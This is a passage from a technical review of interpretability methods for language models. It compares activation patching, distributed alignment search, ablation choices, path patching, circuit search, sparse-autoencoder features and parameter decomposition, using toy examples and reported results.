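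Much of this excess comes from attention. Patching a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position, even when patching the whole state there does not. When the researchers held attention at its values from the base run, the effect at "cherished" fell from 0.86 to 0.09. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58 per cent of the excess but only 10 per cent of the effect of whole-state patching.

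Training DAS to match the total effect doesn't work at these sites, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. Directions trained this way still exceeded the effect of whole-state patching by about as much as those trained with cross-entropy. Directions trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same site came close to it, but this was their training target, so the match doesn't confirm that they represent the right variable. The more informative result is that an untrained direction, the difference between the average activations of two classes of input, also came close in most tasks.

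Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting whole-state patching beside every learned effect. The procedure has three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site, both alone and as an addition to patching one other region of the same layer, and use the context with the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is above 1, don't count the excess as stronger evidence about the site.
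3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating grammatical information, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and found that the sites DAS chose were no better by the standard of whole-state patching. The higher score therefore isn't evidence of better localisation.

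Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no training, but its result still depends on the state of the other nodes. In two layers of Pythia-410M, replacing the states at two words together had about 1.2 times the total effect, because the run mixed source activations with base ones. Testing each site together with one other region finds some cases where two sites must change together, but it can miss a site that matters only when two others also change.

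The check also measures only the size of an effect. Patching the trained residual stream direction for name order had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7 per cent against 123.6), even though other evidence supports that direction. In the small network, patching the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state, so the direction passes the check. The problem is visible only in the hidden units, where the patch sets the second unit to 2 although that unit is zero on every input.

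## Patched states the model never reaches on its own

A whole-state patch copies an activation that the model produced, so it sets each unit to a value the unit can take without intervention. It can still put the network into a state that no input produces, because the copied activation comes from one input and the activations around it come from another. The fourth premise of the usual inference, that the model could be in the patched state, is therefore usually false if taken strictly. It is harder to determine how often this leads researchers to the wrong conclusion.

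### Ordinary values in an impossible combination

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a small example. A layer holds four numbers, and the sign of the output $y$ decides the model's answer:

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

On every natural input, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal and cancel, so the answer depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The table shows the results for a base activation of $(1,1,1,1)$ and a source activation of $(3,3,-1,-1)$.

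| What the patch replaces | State afterwards | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| All four numbers | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| $h_3$ and $h_4$ | (1, 1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 3, 1, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ alone | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| $h_1$ alone | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |

On natural inputs, $h_2$ never affects the answer. Yet patching $h_2$ alone gives exactly the source's output, so a researcher would probably conclude that $h_2$ carries the answer. The values $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$ are each ordinary, but no input gives both.

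Grant and colleagues doubt that such exact cancellation is common in real networks, since it needs two sets of weights that are multiples of each other, or inputs that vary in only a few directions. Broken correlations are much more common. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping values between natural states is guaranteed to give another natural state only if every combination of the individual values occurs naturally.

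To prove this, we choose any combination of values and, for each coordinate, find a natural state that has the chosen value there. We start from the state for the first coordinate, copy in the second coordinate from its state, then the third, and so on. If every swap gives a natural state, then the final state, which is the chosen combination, is natural too.

The same argument applies to attention heads in place of coordinates. Heads don't produce every combination of their separate outputs, so noising one head, such as name mover 9.6, can give a state that no input produces. But the theorem guarantees only that some swaps leave the natural set. A swap between two very similar sentences may stay inside it or close to it.

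### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose nodes A and B are both 1 on half of all inputs and both −1 on the other half. A researcher can remove both nodes in several ways that treat their correlation differently.

| Replacement for A and B | Resulting pairs | Variance of A + B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 4 |
| Zero, or the mean | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Values from two separate random inputs | All four pairs, equally often | 2 |
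| Values from one random input | (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | 4 |

Zero and the mean are the same here, but in a real network they usually differ, and the mean is often closer to what later components normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares the two as ways of removing components that a task doesn't need. Because all components read from the same residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb a later one that matters. The researchers had to keep more components to preserve the model's performance when they used zeros than when they used means.

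Taking both values from one input keeps A and B consistent with each other, but not with the unpatched nodes. If A and B carry the same information about the input and the researcher patches only A, the only value consistent with B is the one A already had. Any replacement that removes this information from A therefore makes A inconsistent with B.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an early attempt to make these choices systematically. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the network computes. For each part that matters, the algorithm substitutes an activation from a random input on which that part should, under the hypothesis, have the same value. The parts that shouldn't matter to a given node all take their activations from one random input, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the researcher counts an attention layer as a single node or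 as one node per head. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research prefers resampling because a component's typical outputs may matter even when their connection to the particular input doesn't. Replacing the outputs with zeros or means also removes their normal variation. But a full resampling test can still mix many inputs in one run, up to 51 for the most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. That test kept 72 per cent of the model's performance, while less detailed versions of the hypothesis kept 84 and 88 per cent. The lower score means the hypothesis left something out, but the missing piece could be a computation or just a correlation between activations that the model relies on.

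Breaking a correlation can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. In the table, drawing A and B separately halves the variance of their sum. If that variance was noise that hurt the model, separate resampling improves performance and so raises the hypothesis's score.

According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), a replacement can do damage by deleting information that later components need or by "spoofing" them with false information. Spoofing may make the model treat the input as a different one, which is often the aim of activation patching, as when Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads. The false information may also contradict what the other nodes carry, which can put later components into states that did not occur in training.

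To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,A=a),\; M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; A=a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that is independent of the input does less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any additional damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling must therefore come from spoofing.

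This additional damage was very large on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling from other IOI sentences, and 33 per cent as much as using the mean. It did 89 per cent as much damage as patching from the same sentence with random names, which is good evidence that closely matched prompts limit the problem. But matched prompts may also do less damage because they share information with the original that the component can still pass on.

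Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation can't eliminate spoofing, since every constant may convey some information to later components. The search also evaluates constants only by the model's output and doesn't require them to resemble natural activations, so a low loss doesn't show that later components are working normally.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations from their natural distribution in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference between two classes of activation, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is a version of DAS. In all three cases, the altered activations were farther on average from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. We can't infer from these averages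 what fraction of interventions moved activations outside their natural distribution. None of the three is an ordinary patch of a whole activation.

Distance alone does not make an intervention misleading. If $\psi$ is everything the network computes after the patched site, a change $v$ has no effect on the output when it belongs to the set

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x)\ \text{for all } x \in X\}$$

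where $X$ is a set of activations. Grant and colleagues call a departure in this set harmless for claims about the computation as a whole, though it may still matter for claims about the steps inside $\psi$. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the patch.

They show that the same intervention can be sound on one input and misleading on another. Their example has four input numbers and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

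$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network chooses class A if the three units sum to more than zero. Class A activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B activations are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The class A average minus the class B average is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to either class B activation changes the answer to A.

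| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,0,1,1)$ plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,0,1,0)$ plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With $(0,0,1,1)$, the answer changes through a unit that the network also uses for real members of class A, while with $(0,0,1,0)$ it changes only through $u_3$, which is zero on all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as equally successful.

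A departure can also have no effect on any prompt the researcher tries but still change the model's answer in another context. Ruling this out would require testing every context, which isn't feasible.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patch is meant to produce, and call the result $h_{CL}$. The penalty pulls the patched activation $\hat h$ towards it in both distance and angle:

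$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering DAS's accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell which departures are harmful for a given claim.

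### Pathways planted in real models

The software in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tries to make this distinction for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It flags a patch if the patched activation is unusually far from natural ones, then labels the patch harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. But a correct patch to an important component should also have a large effect, so effect size is poor evidence of a hidden pathway.

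To test such checks, a researcher needs cases where the right label is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint, created them by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model continues a sentence like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The other is subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys near the cabinet are". Each planted unit computes

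$$a(x) = \max(0,\ u\cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the normalised input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly more than the largest value of $u\cdot x$ on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all these prompts and can become active only when an intervention pushes $x$ beyond its usual range.

Liu and Chen then patched the residual stream at one position in several ways and counted a run as a success when the model gave the source's answer. They repeated each run with the planted units switched off. If the answer changed back, the success had depended on the wrong mechanism.

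Each detector's AUROC measures how well it ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones (0.5 is chance). In three of the four kinds of pathway, at least some neurons or planted units leave their natural range. In the fourth, the signal is spread over 128 neurons, each capped within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual. The AUROC ranges below cover all four models.

| Detector | Gender, units out of range | Gender, all in range | Agreement, units out of range | Agreement, all in range |
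|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation at the patched site | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Moving later activations towards natural combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, distance at the site was worse than guessing at separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones for every model, because the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. A measure that accounts for the local shape of the natural data did no better. Mahalanobis distance, which Nadaf's tool uses, scored from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model,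 task and pathway.

The clamping test looks at what happens after the patch. For each later MLP neuron, the researchers record the range of its activations in natural runs that end in the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the patched run with every such neuron held within its range, and calculate

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

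HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution, and $LD$ is the logit difference after the patch. If clamping lowers the patched logit difference from 4 to 1, and a typical natural difference is 3, then HPC is 1 because the drop equals the typical natural difference.

The high scores for out-of-range units are weaker evidence than they seem. When the planted units are new, their natural range is zero, so clamping does almost the same thing as the operation that defines the correct label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these cases as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test. For in-range pathways, moving activations towards natural combinations helps in some models, but no detector was reliable on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B.

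Training a subspace, as DAS does, greatly increases the risk. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with out-of-range pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the gender task relied mostly on those pathways. On the agreement task, the share ranged from under 1 per cent in GPT-2 small to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS often uses a planted pathway when that is easier than using the natural one.

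In GPT-2 small, they also penalised DAS for pushing later MLP activations away from natural ones. On the gender task, this cut the share of successes that depended mainly on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. But the penalty can guide DAS to the natural mechanism only if that mechanism is available. When they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the variable, nearly all its remaining successes still used the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

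### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often such pathways occur naturally. To estimate that, Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the four models without planted units, adding the IOI task for three of them. They counted a success as suspect if its HPC was above 1.

None of the successful patches that replaced the whole activation was suspect in any model or task. At most 0.2 per cent of successful patches that added an average difference were suspect, and at most 0.8 per cent of successful DAS patches. These results give little evidence that hidden pathways routinely explain successful patches, at least pathways that work by driving individual neurons far outside their range.

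The exception is a restricted form of DAS. Liu and Chen excluded the direction that DAS normally finds, along with one or more of the directions in which activations vary most, and trained DAS on what was left. In Pythia-6.9B, with one of these high-variance directions excluded, none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks was suspect. The variable probably extends over more directions than the researchers excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task were suspect with one high-variance direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four. The share was 12 to 14 per cent on the gender task and zero on IOI.

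All these suspect cases in Qwen occurred at the last token after the same layer. In each, the patch had pushed neurons that are active on natural inputs beyond their usual range. Whole-activation patches at that site produced no such cases, which suggests that the restricted search caused them. Liu and Chen call them only candidates because, without planted units, there is no known answer to check against. Later layers may also respond to the clamping itself, which could make the dependence look larger than it is.

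A result of zero does not rule out a hidden pathway, because the test can miss one. On models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes when units left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when all units stayed within it. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, and only every second layer in the two largest models, so it would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention or acts at another position.

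These gaps matter especially for patches of single heads. When a patch breaks the correlation between two heads, each head's output is typically still ordinary on its own, so checking each neuron's range may not reveal anything unusual about the combination. In addition, Liu and Chen's patches replaced the entire residual stream at one position, so all the earlier writes there still came from a single input. Patching one head mixes writes from two inputs in the same vector, which they did not test.

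## Joint patching and other ways to divide the network

Some researchers try to limit the mixing of writes from two inputs by sending the patch to only one component or by patching several nodes together. Others divide the network into units other than heads and layers, which they hope depend less on one another.

### Patching one connection

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, changes what one chosen component reads. To test the connection from head A to a later head R by noising, a researcher does the following:

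1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store A's output.
2. Run the model on the clean input and store the stream that R reads.
3. In that stored stream, replace A's clean write with its corrupted one.
4. Compute R's output from the altered stream.
5. Run the model on the clean input again with R's new output in place. Components other than R read A's clean write as usual, and those after R also respond to R's new output.

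*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the effect of the connection as

$$s_{AR}(x) = M(x) - M(x;\ A\to R\ \text{corrupted})$$

where $M$ is the output measure. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes from input to output, so that a researcher can test the claim that a behaviour depends on those routes alone.

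Path patching can distinguish a relay from an amplifier. The two earlier networks had the same single-node scores, but patching only the direct connection from A to the output changes the output by 0 in the network with the third node and by 0.5 in the other.

A researcher can also patch several routes together. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna and colleagues wanted to know what MLP layer 10 does with the output of the attention layer just before it. They patched both the route through this MLP straight to the logits and the route that also passes through MLP layer 11. They left routes that bypass MLP layer 10 clean.

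This lets the researcher control which later components respond, but it doesn't help when several components write to the same reader. If R computes $\min(s,1)$, where $s$ is the sum of A's and B's writes, the connections from A and B to R both score zero, just as both nodes did in the noising sweep. R's response to A still depends on what B writes, and R still reads a mixture of two inputs.

There are also many connections to test. GPT-2 small has 11,611 direct connections between its embedding, heads, MLP layers and output, if we count each head's input as one. It has far more complete routes at one position. At each layer, a route can skip the attention or go through one of 12 heads, then skip the MLP or go through it, which gives 26 choices. Twelve layers give $26^{12}$ routes, or about $10^{17}$.

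ACDC makes the search manageable by working backwards from the output. It patches one connection at a time, removes those whose effect is below a threshold, and then tests the connections that feed into what remains. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) shortens the search further by removing unimportant nodes first. With those nodes still ablated, it tests the remaining connections and keeps any whose removal lowers performance below a limit such as 80 per cent.

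Keeping earlier removals in place accounts for some interactions, but the result can then depend on the order of the tests. In the $\min(s,1)$ network, ACDC would remove the connection from A if it tested that one first. Removing the connection from B would then lower the output to 0, so ACDC would keep it. The final circuit would contain B but not A, and testing B first would reverse this. Either circuit is enough to produce the output, but it omits a component that also carries the signal.

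### Searching for sets of nodes

Patching nodes together measures their combined effect, including their interactions, so it directly addresses the assumption that a node's effect doesn't depend on the others. The difficulty is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. At 100 runs a second, testing every subset on one pair of prompts would take nearly eight days.

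Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, avoid most of these combinations by building a set one head at a time. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 B's and C's followed by 50 A's, then measured its preference between two arbitrary words, "various" and "successful". Changing the number of B's from 50 to 150 shifts this preference. Neither word is a right answer, and the aim is to find the heads that cause the shift.

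They score each set in two ways. For removal, they zero the outputs of all its heads and see how much of the shift disappears. For recovery, they replace the outputs with averages from the other count, in both directions, and see how closely the patch reproduces the shift:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

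Here $\Delta$ is the shift in the intact model, $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the shift that remains after zeroing, and $\Gamma$ is the change the patch produces. A patch that produces 1.3 times the shift scores 0.7, so the search doesn't reward overshooting.

The search first cuts the model's 384 heads to 192, according to how much each head's direct contribution to the answer varies with the count. Single-head interventions then reduce these to 48. The search builds a set of up to 12 heads from these 48, repeatedly adding the head that most improves the score of the whole set. This takes at most 510 set evaluations, whereas testing every possible set of 12 would take about 70 billion.

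The last column below gives the result for sets of the same size that Li and colleagues chose by ranking heads on single-head patching.

| Order of symbols | Heads in set | Removal | Recovery | Sum | Sum when ranked singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| C's first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
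| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

When the set has more than one head, the joint search scores 8 to 11 per cent higher. This gain is real but modest, and some of it may have other causes. The search optimises both removal and recovery, while the single-head ranking uses recovery in only one direction. Li and colleagues also chose and evaluated the sets on the same prompts for every order except the random one. For the random order, they evaluated on new sequences and still found the largest gain, so overfitting can't be the only cause.

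Zeroing the chosen heads still removed 61 to 84 per cent of the shift on pairs of counts that the search had not used. The heads didn't always transfer between orders. With eight heads per set, recovery on a different order ranged from 0.89 to −0.84. At −0.84, patching left the model further from the target than it was without a patch.

A greedy search can also miss heads that matter only in combination. In the earlier example where the output is 1 only if at least two of three nodes are clean, each node scores zero alone in both directions, so the scores don't distinguish these nodes from an irrelevant one. The two screening steps make this worse because they also evaluate heads one at a time. Li and colleagues prove that greedy selection scores within a fixed fraction of the best set under certain conditions, one of which rules out cases like this. The proof covers a simpler score with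 no penalty for overshooting. In their tests, adding a head sometimes lowered the actual score.

Ernst and colleagues handle interactions by estimating effects again after each change. In their product example, where the output is $x^2$, the linear estimate for adding $\delta_1$ to $x$ is $2x\delta_1$. Once $\delta_2$ is in place, the new estimate is

$$2x\delta_1 + \delta_1\delta_2$$

With $x = 3$ and both additions equal to 1, the estimate rises from 6 to 7. The true effect of adding $\delta_1$ at that point is 8. The estimate of 7 includes the interaction but leaves out the $\delta_1^2$ term.

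They used this idea to make three language models perform tasks such as translating a word into French without worked examples in the prompt. Their method picks a small set of neurons within the attention heads' outputs and adds a shift to each. It then revises the choice of neurons and the size of the shifts for up to 50 steps. With 64 neurons, average accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model and type of task. Without the revisions, it was between 0.53 and 0.74.

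Interactions probably account for only part of this difference, because the version without revision also scales all its shifts by a single factor, while the full method can set each one separately. The purpose is also different. Ernst and colleagues look for changes that produce a behaviour, as DAS does, and such changes needn't follow the route the model uses when it does the task unaided. Conditional co-ablation applies the same principle to finding backups by measuring heads again after removing the name movers.

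### Features as units

A different approach is to patch smaller units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where each $v_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i$ is its strength on this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat each feature's strength as a node and look for the features behind subject-verb agreement. If a feature really stands for one property, such as a plural subject, patching it comes much closer to changing only the variable of interest.

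They also keep the error term $\epsilon$ as a node, so that the nodes still add up to the model's activation. To evaluate a circuit, they set each node outside it to that node's average and calculate the share of the model's performance that remains. About 100 nodes preserved most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 preserved most of Gemma-2-2B's. When the nodes were neurons, preserving half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit, which mostly handles particular words.

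The comparison favors the features, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because each error node is a whole vector and may carry many variables. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely damaged performance, so the features do not capture everything the model relies on. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP layers did less harm.

Smaller units don't make effects additive, either. Marks and colleagues score nodes with a linear approximation. Their more accurate version averages the gradient over ten points between a node's clean and patched values, which captures curvature like the $\delta_1^2$ term in the product example. Nodes that don't feed into one another can move together in one pass, but each score can then include part of their interaction without separating it from the node's own effect. When one node feeds into another, the two have to move in separate passes, so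 the scores leave out a term like $\delta_1\delta_2$.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to directly measure interaction between features. The researcher keeps random subsets of features, records the model's behaviour for each one, and fits the results as a sum of individual feature effects. The additivity residual is the share of variance that the best-fitting sum can't explain. Adding a term for every pair to the fit shows how much of the residual comes from pairs and how much from larger groups.

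In the three-node example, varying the background shows an interaction even though the noising and denoising sweeps gave a value of zero. If we make each node clean or corrupted at random, half of the eight combinations give an output of 1. The best additive fit assigns 0.5 to each node and explains three quarters of the variance, leaving a residual of one quarter. Pair terms don't reduce this residual, because each pair's interaction changes sign with the state of the third node and averages to zero. Varying the background takes many more runs, and the result depends on how often the researcher keeps each feature.

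*PolySAE* (2026) builds interactions into the autoencoder, with terms for pairs and triples of features. One of its pair terms combines "coffee" and "star" in contexts about Starbucks. These terms help to reconstruct an activation, but they don't measure whether two features jointly affect the model's answer.

### Components trained to be removable

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the weights instead of the activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices that each read one direction and write one direction. A separate network predicts how important each simple matrix is at each position in the text, from 0 for unneeded to 1 for needed. Training pushes as many of these values as possible towards 0.

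The method counts parts as unneeded only if the model's output stays the same for every combination of their removals, including partial ones. Suppose two parts have large effects that cancel, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ did in the earlier four-number example. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method must count both as needed.

This is a direct attempt to build in a form of independence. If the decomposition meets the requirement on an input, the needed parts do the same thing on that input whatever state the others are in. Bushnaq and colleagues want this property so they can combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model. Parts needed for one input shouldn't disrupt the model's computation on another input that doesn't need them.

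This independence is limited, though, because the needed parts may still interact in any way. The requirement also doesn't determine which of two redundant parts is needed. If two parts fed a reader that computes $\min(s,1)$, the method could label one needed and the other unneeded, since the output would be 1 whatever the state of the other part. Pressure to keep few parts would favour this choice.

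The decomposition of their four-layer model has about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 are needed at each position. Nobody can test every combination of the rest, so training uses random removals and removals that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. Under random removal, the evidence is fairly good:

| Parts present | Loss on new text | Share of the original's training compute that reaches this loss |
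|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts removed at random, wholly or partly | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The increases in loss are small, but the last column shows that they correspond to a large share of what the model learned late in training.

The requirement fails under the most damaging removals. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the optimiser's search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts changes the output drastically. They argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an optimiser can add up tiny accidental effects across thousands of inactive parts. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals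 researchers would make in practice, but say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues also made a rough estimate of interaction between parts that feed the same MLP neurons. Two parts get a high value if they have large weights to the same neurons and are often needed at the same positions. Most values were small, and many of the large ones were within groups of related parts or involved a few parts that interact with almost everything. We'd expect this if training discourages unrelated mechanisms from interfering with each other. But the estimate is based on overlap, and they stress that it doesn't measure how much an interaction changes the output. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of joint and separate effects for parameter components yet, like the one for attention heads.

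### Tracing without intervention

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid patching altogether. They run the model once and work backwards from the final vector at the last position. Each vector in the stream is a sum of earlier vectors, and they rate each term $z_j$ by how close it is to the sum $y$:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1\big)$$

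The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the sum of all the proximities gives shares that add up to one. The method keeps the terms whose share is above a threshold, then repeats the process for the vectors that produced those terms.

Finding the routes took 5 seconds for the IOI task, compared with the 8 minutes reported for ACDC. The routes contained most of the heads in the known circuit, along with several that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed those general heads by subtracting the results for sentences with three different names.

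The method changes nothing in the model, so it creates no artificial state and gives later components nothing to compensate for. It also works on a single prompt, which Ferrando and Voita consider a major advantage over patching. In the greater-than task, they found that a contrast prompt whose year ends in 01 still activates the relevant heads, because the model still has to pick a larger number. When the year ended in 00 instead, those heads became less important. They conclude that patching results depend too much on the researcher's choice of template.

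The objection is that a term's closeness to a sum doesn't measure its causal effect. Suppose $z_1 = (10, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$, so their sum is $y = (10, 1)$. The formula gives $z_1$ a share of 10/11 and $z_2$ a share of 1/11, but if the next component reads only the second entry, only $z_2$ affects it. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads affect name movers. It can include an S-inhibition head only because the head's output makes up a large enough part of the residual stream.

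*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a related point about choosing SAE features by how closely they track a behaviour. Two models of how the output responds to its features can agree on all natural data and still differ along a direction in which those data never vary. Moving the activation along that direction would have different effects under the two models, and a researcher could not learn from observation alone which effect to expect. Ferrando and Voita's agreement with the IOI circuit is useful evidence that their routes pick out relevant heads, but researchers originally established that circuit by patching.
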